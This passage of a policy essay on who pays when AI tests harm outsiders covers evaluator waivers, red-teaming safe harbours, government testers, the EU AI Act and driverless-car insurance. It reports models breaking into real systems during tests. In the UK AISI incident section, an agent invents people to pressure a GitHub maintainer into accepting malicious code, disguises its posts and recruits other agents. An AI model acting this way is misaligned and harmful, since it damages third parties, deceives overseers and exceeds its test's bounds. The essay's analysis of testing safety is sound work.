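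Fear of liability could also make tests less realistic. According to Semafor's source, Irregular cut off all internet access for the models it tests after the break-ins, and does not plan to restore it until it has a new way to contain them. That seems right for now, but Irregular argues that some tests need controlled internet access. An evaluator that has to pay for every accident might never restore that access.

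Another argument is that evaluators who fear being sued will keep quiet about their findings. This argument covers two different fears, and a cross-waiver helps with only one.

An evaluator may be afraid to report its own mistakes. The Record noted that Irregular gave no total number of incidents and few specifics. Fear of lawsuits may be one reason, though Irregular has not said so. A waiver would not remove that fear, because the businesses whose systems the models entered have waived nothing and could use any admission against Irregular. Insurance could discourage reporting further, since liability policies commonly forbid the insured to admit fault without the insurer's consent. A policy for AI tests should expressly allow prompt and detailed reports.

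An evaluator may also be afraid to publish findings that embarrass the developer. A waiver could help, but only if it covers claims over publication, such as breach of confidence. A waiver limited to losses from accidents would leave the developer free to sue over the report.

### Access that the developer controls

A developer can pressure an evaluator without suing it, by cutting off the evaluator's access. The published terms for METR have improved on this point, though unevenly.

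Under its older terms, Anthropic could veto or redact METR's work. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reported in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic had made no redactions and that they had changed none of their conclusions during its review. In October, Anthropic gave six METR researchers company laptops, office space and access to internal tools, roughly what its own risk staff have. Сизов (2026) reported in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that Anthropic also gave up its veto. Anthropic can still demand redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks they are justified.

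The first results were mixed. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, which is much broader than those categories. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers, so readers have to take the conclusions largely on trust. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to tell readers about the redactions, and it did both, which is good evidence that it will say things Anthropic might prefer it did not.

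For its separate investigation of the break-ins, METR has access to a wide range of transcripts and to Anthropic staff, who may share confidential information. The initial agreement runs for eight weeks and can be extended only if both sides agree, though Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as it needs.

Critics doubt that METR can be independent on such terms. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. Gyges also quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. METR says that AI companies have given it access to their models and credits for using them. An indemnity would give METR one more thing to lose. If Anthropic could cancel it after a critical report, METR might face claims over past tests without protection. The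 indemnity should therefore continue after the contract ends, and it should not depend on what the evaluator finds or publishes.

Staff from Accenture, a very large consulting firm, will test models and safeguards from inside Anthropic, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic writes there that the safety of its models "remains our responsibility". It would be useful to know whether the contract also makes Anthropic responsible for claims from outsiders.

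A single claim is very unlikely to bankrupt Accenture, so the best argument for a full waiver does not apply to it. Its independence is also questionable. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic's fees are presumably a small part of Accenture's income, but the two are also business partners. Anthropic (2025) announced that about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on Claude as part of a joint effort to sell it to large companies. An evaluator with that much business at stake is unlikely to sue, with or without a waiver.

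Control over the test should count as well as size. When METR's researchers work on Anthropic's laptops and network, they are in much the same position as employees, whose employer normally pays for their honest mistakes, so it seems fair for Anthropic to cover them in full. Irregular built the environment that failed, so it should keep some of the risk, but no more than it can pay.

*Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic says pooled or government funding for evaluators would be better than paying them directly. The same is true of insurance. If several developers paid into one policy for evaluators, no single developer could cancel an evaluator's cover over a report it disliked.

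## Protection for independent red-teamers

Irregular and METR could negotiate with Anthropic before they tested its models. An independent researcher who uses an ordinary account to test a released model is bound by the standard customer terms, which usually forbid trying to make the model misbehave. Researchers have therefore asked AI companies for a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against people who follow stated conditions. (Some AI bills use the same term for rules that shield developers.) Several companies now offer some version of this promise, but it doesn't compensate outsiders whom the researcher harms.

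### What an uninvited tester risks

The most likely penalty for an independent red-teamer is a closed account. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) found that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others prohibited many standard red-teaming methods, such as jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. To their knowledge, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts during public-interest research. The artist Reid Southen, one of the paper's authors, repeatedly lost access to Midjourney's image generator after helping to show that it copied existing pictures. Repeated suspensions without refunds soon cost hundreds of dollars.

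A company could also sue a red-teamer for breach of its terms or under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. It is unclear whether tricking a chatbot counts as unauthorised access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people who are allowed into part of a computer system do not break the Act merely by using that part for a forbidden purpose. Under that ruling, an ordinary jailbreak looks fairly safe legally, but a prompt that extracts another customer's files would be much riskier.

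A developer might also sue under copyright law. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act bans getting around technical locks on copyrighted works, and a developer could argue that its safety filters are such locks. Researchers petitioned for an exemption, but the US Copyright Office turned them down in October 2024, largely because it thought the real obstacle to their research was the companies' control over accounts.

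Outsiders may also have claims against researchers, because companies now sell agents that browse websites, send emails and use other firms' software. OpenAI (2026) invites researchers to test whether an attacker can hijack its agents with planted text. If such a test reaches a real business, that business can sue the researcher or call the police.

### What researchers asked for

Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers make two promises. In the legal safe harbour, a developer agrees not to sue or threaten anyone who does good-faith research and follows its disclosure rules. The developer treats the research as authorised under the computer-crime statute, makes no section 1201 claim and waives any terms of use that forbid the work. In the technical safe harbour, the developer makes reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts, hears appeals against suspensions and does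 not restrict research just because the results might hurt the company.

Researchers would have to report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. They would also have to avoid damaging systems or harming users. Anyone who came across other people's data would have to stop, report it and delete all copies.

Researchers' protection depends largely on who decides whether their work was in good faith. Meta and Anthropic had reserved that decision for themselves, so a researcher whose results embarrassed either company could not rely on its promises. The 2024 proposal would let researchers defend their conduct in court by showing that they followed published rules.

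One objection is that criminals would pose as researchers. Longpre and colleagues answer that protection would depend on what people did, so someone who misused a flaw would get none. This works well for lawsuits, which happen afterwards, but less well for account suspensions, because a developer has to decide whether to block suspicious activity while it is happening. The paper therefore suggests that universities, non-profits or a government research programme could vet researchers in advance.

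The paper's abstract speaks of "indemnifying" safety research, but none of the commitments it lists would pay an outsider's claim.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), a follow-up by Longpre and others, focuses more on what happens after someone finds a flaw. It asks developers to accept reports about a broad range of flaws, not just security bugs, and to give the people who report them a legal safe harbour. It also proposes a standard reporting form, rules of engagement for researchers, and shared infrastructure for passing reports to everyone affected. Faster warnings could reduce outsiders' losses, but this proposal does not create a fund to cover those losses either.

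### What developers have adopted

OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "academic model safety research" after reading a draft of Longpre and colleagues' 2024 paper, but they still found the scope ambiguous. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (February 2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection.

In July 2025, the EU published a code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes as voluntary. Under the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), developers who sign promise no "legal or technical retaliation" against independent external evaluators for testing a model or publishing the results. Evaluators lose this protection if they intentionally disrupt the model, misuse user data or endanger public safety, so they should keep it after an honest accident. They must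 also follow the developer's disclosure procedure, which normally cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days. However, the promise seems to cover only evaluators the developer has selected, so it would not protect someone who simply opened an account.

HackerOne, a platform through which companies receive reports from outside hackers, launched a safe harbour for AI research in January 2026. Companies must opt in, whereas HackerOne's older safe harbour for ordinary software is on by default. Under HackerOne's guidance, a company should not decide alone whether research was in good faith, and may not withdraw protection retroactively. This addresses the main weakness Longpre and colleagues had found. The protection covers only AI systems that the company owns or controls, according to SiliconANGLE's *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor* (2026).

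Developers also offer bug bounties, which are rewards for reporting certain flaws. OpenAI's safety bounty covers attacks that hijack agents at least half the time, but it excludes jailbreaks. Its separate bounty on biological risks requires researchers to apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Google's AI bounty excludes problems such as hallucinations, according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*. A flaw that earns no reward may still matter to the public, and the person looking for it may be unsure whether the safe harbour applies.

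### How software security handles it

In May 2022, the US Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to charge people under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. To qualify, researchers must be testing for, investigating or correcting a security flaw, must work in a way "designed to avoid any harm to individuals or the public", and must use the results mainly to improve security. Looking for flaws in order to extort money does not qualify. Under the policy, breaking an access rule in a website's terms is also not enough by itself for a federal charge.

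Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* points out that researchers can still face civil lawsuits. State prosecutors can also make their own charging decisions. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal officer, said in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research* that the DOJ charging policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". For example, a person who checks whether a chatbot encourages self-harm is not obviously looking for a security flaw.

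Bounty terms deal with claims the company itself could bring against researchers. In its *Bounty Program Guidelines*, Microsoft promises not to sue researchers or report them to the police for accidental or good-faith violations, but it keeps the "sole right" to decide which violations qualify. The same safe harbour covers its Copilot AI products, for which the *Copilot Bounty Program* offers up to $30,000 per report. The terms also cap what a researcher can recover from Microsoft at $100. Researchers therefore give up nearly as much as contracted evaluators would under a mutual waiver, but receive only a conditional promise from Microsoft.

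Even a signed contract can fail to protect a tester. In 2019, Iowa's state court administration hired the security firm Coalfire to test its buildings and networks. Coalfire's testers, De Mercurio and Wynn, write in *De Mercurio and Wynn's Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County* (2026) that the client had authorised physical tests at five locations. On 11 September, officers found them at the Dallas County Courthouse at night. Six officers told them they were free to go, according to *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard* (2026), but the county sheriff then had them arrested. KrebsOnSecurity reported that they were jailed on burglary charges, with bail set at $100,000.

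Prosecutors dropped the charges in January 2020. The two men sued, and in January 2026 the county agreed to pay them $600,000.

Security Today's *Security Testers Charged With Breaking Into Iowa Courthouses Cleared* (2020) blames the case on a miscommunication between the police and the state courts. That seems to understate the dispute, which was about whose permission counted. The sheriff's position was that the state had no right to let anyone break into a county building. AI researchers can easily run into the same problem when an agent made by one company acts on a website that belongs to another.

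### Outsiders have promised nothing

Microsoft's terms say it cannot "in any way offer to defend, indemnify, or otherwise protect" researchers against third parties. HackerOne's *Gold Standard Safe Harbor Statement* likewise warns that third parties are not bound. If a third party sues, the company that adopted the statement promises only to make it known that the research was in good faith. *Safe Harbor*, a template from the disclose.io project, has much the same wording. A company's word that a researcher acted in good faith could help against a charge of deliberate hacking, but it would do little in a negligence case, because people can act in good faith and still be careless.

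As a further protection, Microsoft will pass on the substance of a report about another company's product only after that company promises in writing not to sue. This could work well when the other company needs to learn about a flaw, but it does not help when the test has already broken that company's system. Because Microsoft keeps the researcher's name confidential, the victim may not know whom to sue.

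Congress could bind outsiders by statute. In a 2024 memo for the Federation of American Scientists, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre asked it to create a safe harbour for research on generative AI. But a statute that also blocked outsiders' claims would leave them to bear their own losses, unless it provided another way to compensate them.

Suppose a researcher with $40,000 in savings tests whether planted text can hijack a shopping agent. The agent leaves the test page and cancels orders at a real shop, which loses $300,000. The developer has promised not to sue the researcher, but that promise doesn't bind the shop. If a court allows the shop's claim for a purely financial loss, the shop can collect at most $40,000 from the researcher. To get the rest from the developer, it would probably have to prove that the developer was careless too.

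### Insurance or an indemnity

Suppose the researcher could spend a day, worth $2,000, building a sealed copy of the shop, and that this would cut the chance of the accident from 2% to 1%. The expected loss would fall by $3,000, so the work is worth doing. But because the researcher can lose only $40,000, the work would reduce the researcher's expected payments by just $400. Protecting the researcher from claims would therefore remove an incentive that was already too small to justify the day's work.

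Liability probably affects whether independent red-teamers test at all more than how carefully they test. A 2% chance of losing all one's savings is a large risk to take for work that may earn nothing. Covering their liability could therefore lead to more research without making each test much more dangerous, though more tests would also mean more accidents.

Under **group insurance**, a platform, university or professional body would buy one policy for many researchers. Fairly priced cover for this test would cost $3,000 with the sealed copy and $6,000 without it. Few hobbyists would pay that, so developers would probably have to fund it. The policy would need to cover lost data and income. It would also need to distinguish deliberately attacking a model from deliberately harming a shop, because liability insurers commonly exclude intentional harm.

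An insurer could not easily check how thousands of hobbyists work. If 5,000 people shared a policy and later premiums rose to recover one $300,000 claim, each would pay an extra $60 and so have little financial reason to be careful. The organiser would have more reason, since it would face the whole increase, and it could set rules and expel people who broke them. Longpre and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for access, in which vetting organisations take responsibility for misuse through the accounts they authorise. Making these organisations pay damages as well would give them a strong reason to check whom they authorise, but many universities might then refuse to vouch for anyone.

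**An indemnity from the developer** would get the shop paid as soon as it proved the researcher liable. It would also give the developer a reason to prevent accidents. The developer could build a single sealed copy for all researchers to share, which would be much cheaper than each researcher building their own.

A developer probably wouldn't promise unlimited coverage to researchers it doesn't know. It could reasonably ask them to register tests in which an agent can reach outside systems, and cap what it would pay for each test. But registration would let a developer turn away its critics, so an independent body should decide who qualifies. Group insurance would still help researchers whom no developer wants to cover. Researchers whose tests stay inside a chat window have little need for either developer coverage or group insurance.

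Bounties could replace the lost incentive to take care. Microsoft pays a standard $5,000 for a complete report of a critical flaw and refuses to reward people who break its testing rules. If skipping the sealed copy meant forfeiting the bounty, a researcher with an even chance of earning $5,000 would lose $2,500 in expected reward by skipping it. That is more than the $2,000 the copy costs, and far more than the $400 at stake in a lawsuit. The bounty works only if the company can tell how the researcher ran the test, and it would not influence people who do not want a reward. Those people would still have to consider the risk of prosecution, which no insurer or developer can take over, and the federal policy protects them only if they designed the test to avoid harm.

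## Government testers and European supervised tests

An independent researcher may have only a few thousand pounds to compensate a victim. A government can pay almost any claim, but it can be harder to sue than a company. Government liability became a practical question in July 2026, when AI agents targeted real people on the internet during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI).

### What AISI's agents did

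According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), staff ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models in a test environment that AISI had built. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against outsiders. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project on GitHub. It invented several people to press the project's maintainer to approve the change, and when someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the change. One agent also posted public messages offering to work with other agents, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

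AISI's security staff noticed on 28 July that data was leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. They stopped every run within an hour of the alert, but the agents had been acting against outsiders since 25 July. Nobody had set up live monitoring of the test itself.

AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, though it reports that some actions had a limited effect. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs as having affected real people and organisations. Both accounts can be true, because an unpaid maintainer who spends an evening arguing with invented colleagues has been affected but has no lost wages to claim.

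### Who accepted responsibility

In *Control. Ownership. Perspective*, Ciaran Martin, who used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that the operation belonged to AISI and not to the labs, so AISI is responsible for it. He also credits AISI with accepting this. AISI itself was more guarded, writing that its design choices had enabled the behaviour "to some degree". It promised to change its tests but did not offer to pay anyone.

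*Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026) would be more useful to a claimant's lawyer. In it, Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, told Parliament that existing security practices and comprehensive monitoring would "almost certainly" have prevented the summer's incidents. He added that the affected organisations had all met their local cybersecurity standards, which makes it harder to blame the victims. His statement did not mention compensation.

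The timing also counts against AISI. On 21 July, four days before AISI's agents began to misbehave, OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack. AISI concedes that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. In its defence, four days was little time to respond, and the labs were testing in much the same way.

Lowenstein Sandler, a US law firm, warns against treating the OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI incidents as one kind of failure. The differences also matter for liability. OpenAI can point to a previously unknown software flaw, and Anthropic to a misunderstanding with its evaluator, but AISI opened the connection on purpose. Pinsent Masons, another law firm, notes in its summary of the technical report that AISI also never told the agents what they were forbidden to do online.

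Anthropic may share some of the blame. In its first response, quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), Anthropic called for "a broader conversation" about safe evaluation. In October, AISI (2026) concluded that failures in the model's alignment (how reliably it acts as intended) had contributed, but also that test environments must prevent harm no matter how a model behaves.

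Anthropic's research on its separate break-ins supports the case against the model. In a simulated hacking task with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models did so about 30% of the time, so better training can apparently reduce the danger. But Anthropic built the simulation after the break-ins, so much of this evidence would be hindsight in a negligence case.

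### Suing the British government

The Crown Proceedings Act 1947 ended the British government's general immunity from tort claims and made it liable for its employees' wrongs much as a private employer is. AISI is part of a government department (Dunton 2026, *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*), so a claimant would normally sue that department.

An AI agent is not a Crown employee, so the claim would have to rest on what AISI's staff did. They left internet access open without live monitoring. In some runs, they also misconfigured the instructions, so the agent wrongly treated the task as impossible to solve within bounds. That sounds like ordinary carelessness, and a court would have little reason to treat it differently because the staff were civil servants.

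UK Human Rights Blog's *Leaky sandboxes and bursting reservoirs* (2026), written by barristers, looks at two alternatives to negligence. One is *Rylands v Fletcher*, a Victorian case about a reservoir that flooded a neighbour's mine. It made people strictly liable when something dangerous they keep on their land escapes, as long as the type of harm was foreseeable. The barristers doubt that judges would extend the rule to AI. The rule fits AISI's case especially badly because the agents used a connection that AISI had given them, so nothing escaped.

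The other alternative is trespass to goods, which covers direct interference with someone's property. In 2026, an English court held Saudi Arabia liable in trespass for infecting a critic's phones with spyware. But that infection was deliberate, and the blog reports no known current case about entering a database by accident.

English courts also seldom award damages in negligence for purely financial loss, so a British company in Hugging Face's position would face much the same problem against AISI as Hugging Face does in California. Two further rules protect the government but not companies. In an ordinary tort claim, a court can declare that the government acted unlawfully but cannot issue an injunction to stop it. A successful claimant also cannot have government property seized, though this hardly matters because the government pays the judgments against it.

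Taxpayers, not the people who designed the test, would pay the damages, so liability puts less direct pressure on a public tester than on a company with shareholders. Publicity seems to have put enough pressure on AISI in this case. AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests and resumed most of its testing about two months later, after tightening internet access and adding live monitoring, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

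### Suing the American government

The US counterpart to AISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Department of Commerce. Someone harmed by one of its tests would have to use the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946, which lets people sue the federal government for its employees' negligence. They must first file the claim with the agency, normally within two years, and can go to court if the agency denies it or does not answer within six months. A judge decides the case without a jury and cannot award punitive damages.

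The largest obstacle is the exception for "discretionary functions". The government is not liable for decisions that involve judgement and that officials could base on public policy, even if they judged badly. If US officials had run AISI's test, they could say that they weighed realism against risk and chose to allow internet access, which is close to how AISI describes its own decision. A private lab that made the same decision would not have this defence. A victim would have a better chance challenging the misconfigured instructions, because nobody chose those for policy reasons.

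The Act also rules out strict liability. In *Laird v. Nelms* (1972), the Supreme Court rejected property owners' claim for damage from a military plane's sonic boom because they could not show negligence. The government is also not liable for the negligence of independent contractors, so if it hired a private evaluator to run the test, the victim might have to sue the evaluator.

| | Company | UK government | US government |
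|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability for a test | Possible, but unlikely | Possible, but unlikely | No |
| General exception for policy choices | No | No, though judges may be cautious | Yes |
| Court order to stop the tests | Yes | Not in an ordinary tort claim | Not under the Tort Claims Act |
| Able to pay a large award | Depends on the company | Yes | Yes |

*The table compares tort claims by a victim in the tester's own country.*

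Victims have a harder time getting compensation when a foreign government ran the test. The Tort Claims Act excludes injuries suffered in a foreign country, so a British business harmed by a US government test could not use it. An American harmed by a British test would probably have to sue in Britain. In 2017, a federal appeals court in Washington held that a US citizen could not sue Ethiopia over spyware on his computer in Maryland, because part of the wrong had happened abroad. GitHub is an American company, so tests like AISI's could realistically raise this problem.

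### What the testing agreements leave open

The British government published memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025. The memoranda describe cooperation on research and safety, but they are not legally binding and do not settle who pays if a test harms an outsider. The US government announced testing agreements with the same two companies in August 2024. The announcement covered access to models before and after release but did not mention compensation.

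Without an agreement, ordinary law determines who pays. Suppose AISI paid a British victim £2 million and then asked an English court to make Anthropic contribute. The court would first have to find that Anthropic was also liable to the victim. If it put Anthropic's share at 25%, AISI would recover £500,000. AISI and Anthropic would have to argue in public about whether the model or the test environment was more to blame, while trying to investigate the incident together.

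A written indemnity would avoid that argument, but AISI is in a weak position to demand one because developers give it models voluntarily. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had left AISI out of pre-release testing for the first time, while giving access to similar US organisations. Observers saw a protectionist trend among US developers. The report did not connect the decision to the July incident. By 12 October, AISI was testing the latest generation of models, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

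The Cabinet Office also wants to find ways to identify and report AI near misses. Victims would benefit if the reports reached them, since a business can't claim compensation for an intrusion it never notices. But the government's plans so far cover only reporting and emergency response, not who pays.

### Which tests the EU AI Act covers

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, sets out who stays liable when a regulator supervises an AI test, but many frontier tests fall outside these rules. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market or into service. The exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as temporarily trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data and check that it meets the Act's requirements.

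If OpenAI had run the Hugging Face test in Paris, the Act would probably have exempted the unreleased research model, because the test reached the real world only by accident and nobody was trying out the model for its intended purpose. So the Act's testing rules are stricter for a planned trial of hiring software than for a hacking test of an unreleased model. The exemption would be harder to apply to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released.

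The exclusion does not protect OpenAI from lawsuits, because victims sue under national law. Hugging Face might do better under French law than in California. French courts have no general rule against compensating purely financial loss, so they could award the cost of an investigation if OpenAI had been careless. German negligence law is much closer to California's.

For tests that the Act does cover, there are two routes:

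- **A regulatory sandbox**, under Article 57, is a programme in which a national authority supervises the development and testing of a system for a limited time before release. The authority agrees a plan with the company, gives guidance and can stop the test if it cannot reduce a serious risk. (It is a legal arrangement, not a sealed test environment.)
- **Real-world testing outside a sandbox**, under Article 60, is for certain high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or education. The company needs an approved plan and must register the test, which can last six months, with a possible extension of another six. Qualified people must oversee it, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions.

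Under Article 61, people who take part in an Article 60 test must normally give informed consent, and they can withdraw at any time. This works for a job applicant who agrees to let experimental software assess an application, but it does little for a company whose server an agent enters by mistake, because nobody knew to ask the company for consent. The harm to the company may also be harder to reverse. An employer can reconsider a rejected applicant, but nobody can reliably undo the copying of a private database.

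Under the 2024 text of the Act, these testing provisions apply from 2 August 2026, which UK Human Rights Blog gives as the start date for most of the Act. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amendments that would delay the main duties for high-risk systems, in some cases until December 2027 or August 2028. The same package would let the Commission's AI Office run a sandbox for systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, which would suit frontier developers better than the national sandboxes. Victims keep their rights under national law even if the Act is delayed.

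### No fine, but still liable

Under Article 57(12) of the AI Act, a company in a sandbox remains liable under EU and national law for any damage its experiments do to third parties. But if it keeps to the sandbox plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith, the authorities may not fine it for breaking the Act. This protection also covers fines under other laws, such as data protection law, if the authorities responsible for those laws helped supervise the test and gave guidance.

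Protection from fines can be worth a lot to a large company. Many breaches of the Act carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €60 million. For small companies, the limit is the lower of the two figures. Article 60 also leaves companies liable for damage done in real-world tests, but it does not give them the same protection from fines.

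This arrangement gives companies a reason to test where a regulator can watch them, and it takes nothing from victims. It may help victims slightly, because a small company that avoids a fine has more money left for compensation. However, a company can follow the regulator's advice faithfully and still have to pay for the harm that results. If the advice was bad, the victim or the company might try to recover money from the regulator, but the Act gives them no special right to do so, and national laws often make such claims difficult.

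### Product liability usually starts too late

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects even without proof that they were careless. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose documents, as UK Human Rights Blog explains, and can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses or if the product obviously malfunctioned.

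A manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service, and this defence will usually cover a model still in pre-release evaluation. "Putting into service" means the first use of the product in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, if nobody has placed it on the market before. A laboratory test seems a poor fit for that definition, although a lawyer could argue that a company's internal test in Paris qualifies. But in a staged deployment, supplying an early version to a few business customers in the EU probably counts as placing it on the market, even if the developer calls it a preview.

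The directive would do little for most victims of the 2026 break-ins. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the destruction or corruption of data not used professionally. Someone could claim if a released agent deleted their family photographs, but Hugging Face could not claim for its servers or its investigation. Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987 is narrower still because its definition of a product excludes software.

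The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. It would have helped businesses as well as individuals. Victims would still have had to show fault, but courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that the defendant's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. The directive would have been most useful to a victim who, unlike Hugging Face, could not tell which lab had caused the damage.

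### Who covers a company that cannot pay

The EU gives up fines but leaves the company to compensate anyone harmed, whereas under US launch law the government joins the waivers and may pay very large claims. This difference matters most when the company is small.

Suppose a start-up with €1 million in assets causes €5 million of damage in an EU sandbox. It followed its plan, so it pays no fine. If the victims win, they collect at most €1 million, leaving at least €4 million uncompensated. Under a launch-style scheme with €3 million of compulsory insurance, the insurer would pay €3 million and the government might pay the remaining €2 million. Even if the government refused, the insurance and the start-up's assets would give the victims €4 million. In this example, most of the improvement comes from insurance rather than public money.

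The AI Act does not require companies to insure their tests. EU law on drug trials, like Article 61 of the AI Act, normally requires participants' informed consent, but it also requires each country to have insurance, a guarantee or a similar arrangement to compensate participants who are hurt. An equivalent rule for AI tests would also have to cover bystanders, because the people hurt in the 2026 tests were not participants.

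## Self-driving car tests and compulsory insurance

California already requires companies to have a permit and either $5 million of insurance or an approved substitute before they test self-driving cars on public roads. Pedestrians have not agreed to these tests, just as Hugging Face did not agree to OpenAI's.

### Three permits

The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) runs the scheme and adopted new rules in April 2026. A company has to work through three stages, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026):

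- **Testing with a driver.** A trained person sits behind the wheel, watches the road and must be able to take over immediately.
- **Driverless testing.** Nobody sits in the driver's seat, though remote staff may help a car that gets stuck.
- **Deployment.** The car goes into ordinary use.

In California, the maker of a driverless passenger car must complete 50,000 test miles at each testing stage before it can apply for deployment, and the maker of a heavy truck must complete 500,000. The California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* requires the company to test the vehicle first away from public roads, in conditions that imitate them as closely as practicable. The company must also submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. The company may not charge passengers during testing.

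Testing continues after deployment. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* normally requires a company to complete another 25,000 test miles before it changes the conditions in which its deployed cars may drive. Companies must also report system failures and hard braking, so the DMV can learn about near misses as well as crashes. If the DMV sees a danger, it can limit how many cars a company runs and how fast, where and in what weather they drive.

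If AI testing followed the same pattern, an agent would start in a sealed copy of the internet. It would then go online with somebody watching every run and ready to stop it, and would run unattended only after that. In July 2026, AISI's agents were online with no live monitoring, which was in effect the driverless stage.

The new rules may not last. The law firm Covington (2026) reports that the California Teamsters union has vowed to challenge them in court, and that some state and federal politicians have promised to overturn them.

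### What the $5 million covers

The financial requirement is much cruder than the permits. Every company must show that it can pay $5 million for deaths, injuries and property damage, whether it tests three cars in an empty suburb or 500 in San Francisco. Launch law, by contrast, ties the insurance to the maximum probable loss of each launch. The California rule refers to "a judgment or judgments", so the $5 million seems to be a total for all claims, not an amount for each crash. A company that moves on to deployment must show additional cover.

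The $5 million requirement has not kept up with inflation. The testing rules that Autoblog (2014) reprinted set the same amount, which is equivalent to about $7 million today.

A company can meet the requirement in three ways, which have different effects on victims and on the company's incentives:

| Form of cover | Who pays the victim | Who bears the loss in the end |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance | The insurer | The insurer |
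| Surety bond | The bond company, if the tester does not pay | Normally the tester, if it has the money |
| Self-insurance | The tester | The tester |

Under a surety bond, a bond company guarantees the tester's debt. If the bond company has to pay a victim, it can normally demand the money back from the tester. A bond therefore protects the victim while a solvent tester still pays for its own carelessness. That would suit a rich AI developer well but a small evaluator badly, because the bond company's demand could bankrupt the evaluator.

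Self-insurance gives victims the least protection. As of 2024, the California Code of Regulations' *Certificate of Self-Insurance* required self-insuring companies to have audited accounts showing a net worth of at least $5 million over the previous three years. But a start-up can spend that much between the audit and a crash, leaving less to compensate victims.

### Uber's test in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a Volvo, was driving itself, with one operator, Rafaela Vasquez, behind the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before it hit her but had never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber disabled the Volvo's built-in emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving.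 Vasquez had been looking at her phone.

Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks, for an undisclosed sum. An Arizona prosecutor found no basis in 2019 for criminal charges against the company. Another prosecutor charged Vasquez, the operator, with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' supervised probation.

That division looks unfair given what the NTSB found. A few months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. Cameras recorded the operators, but managers rarely checked the footage. A second operator or regular checks would have cost little compared with the harm of a death.

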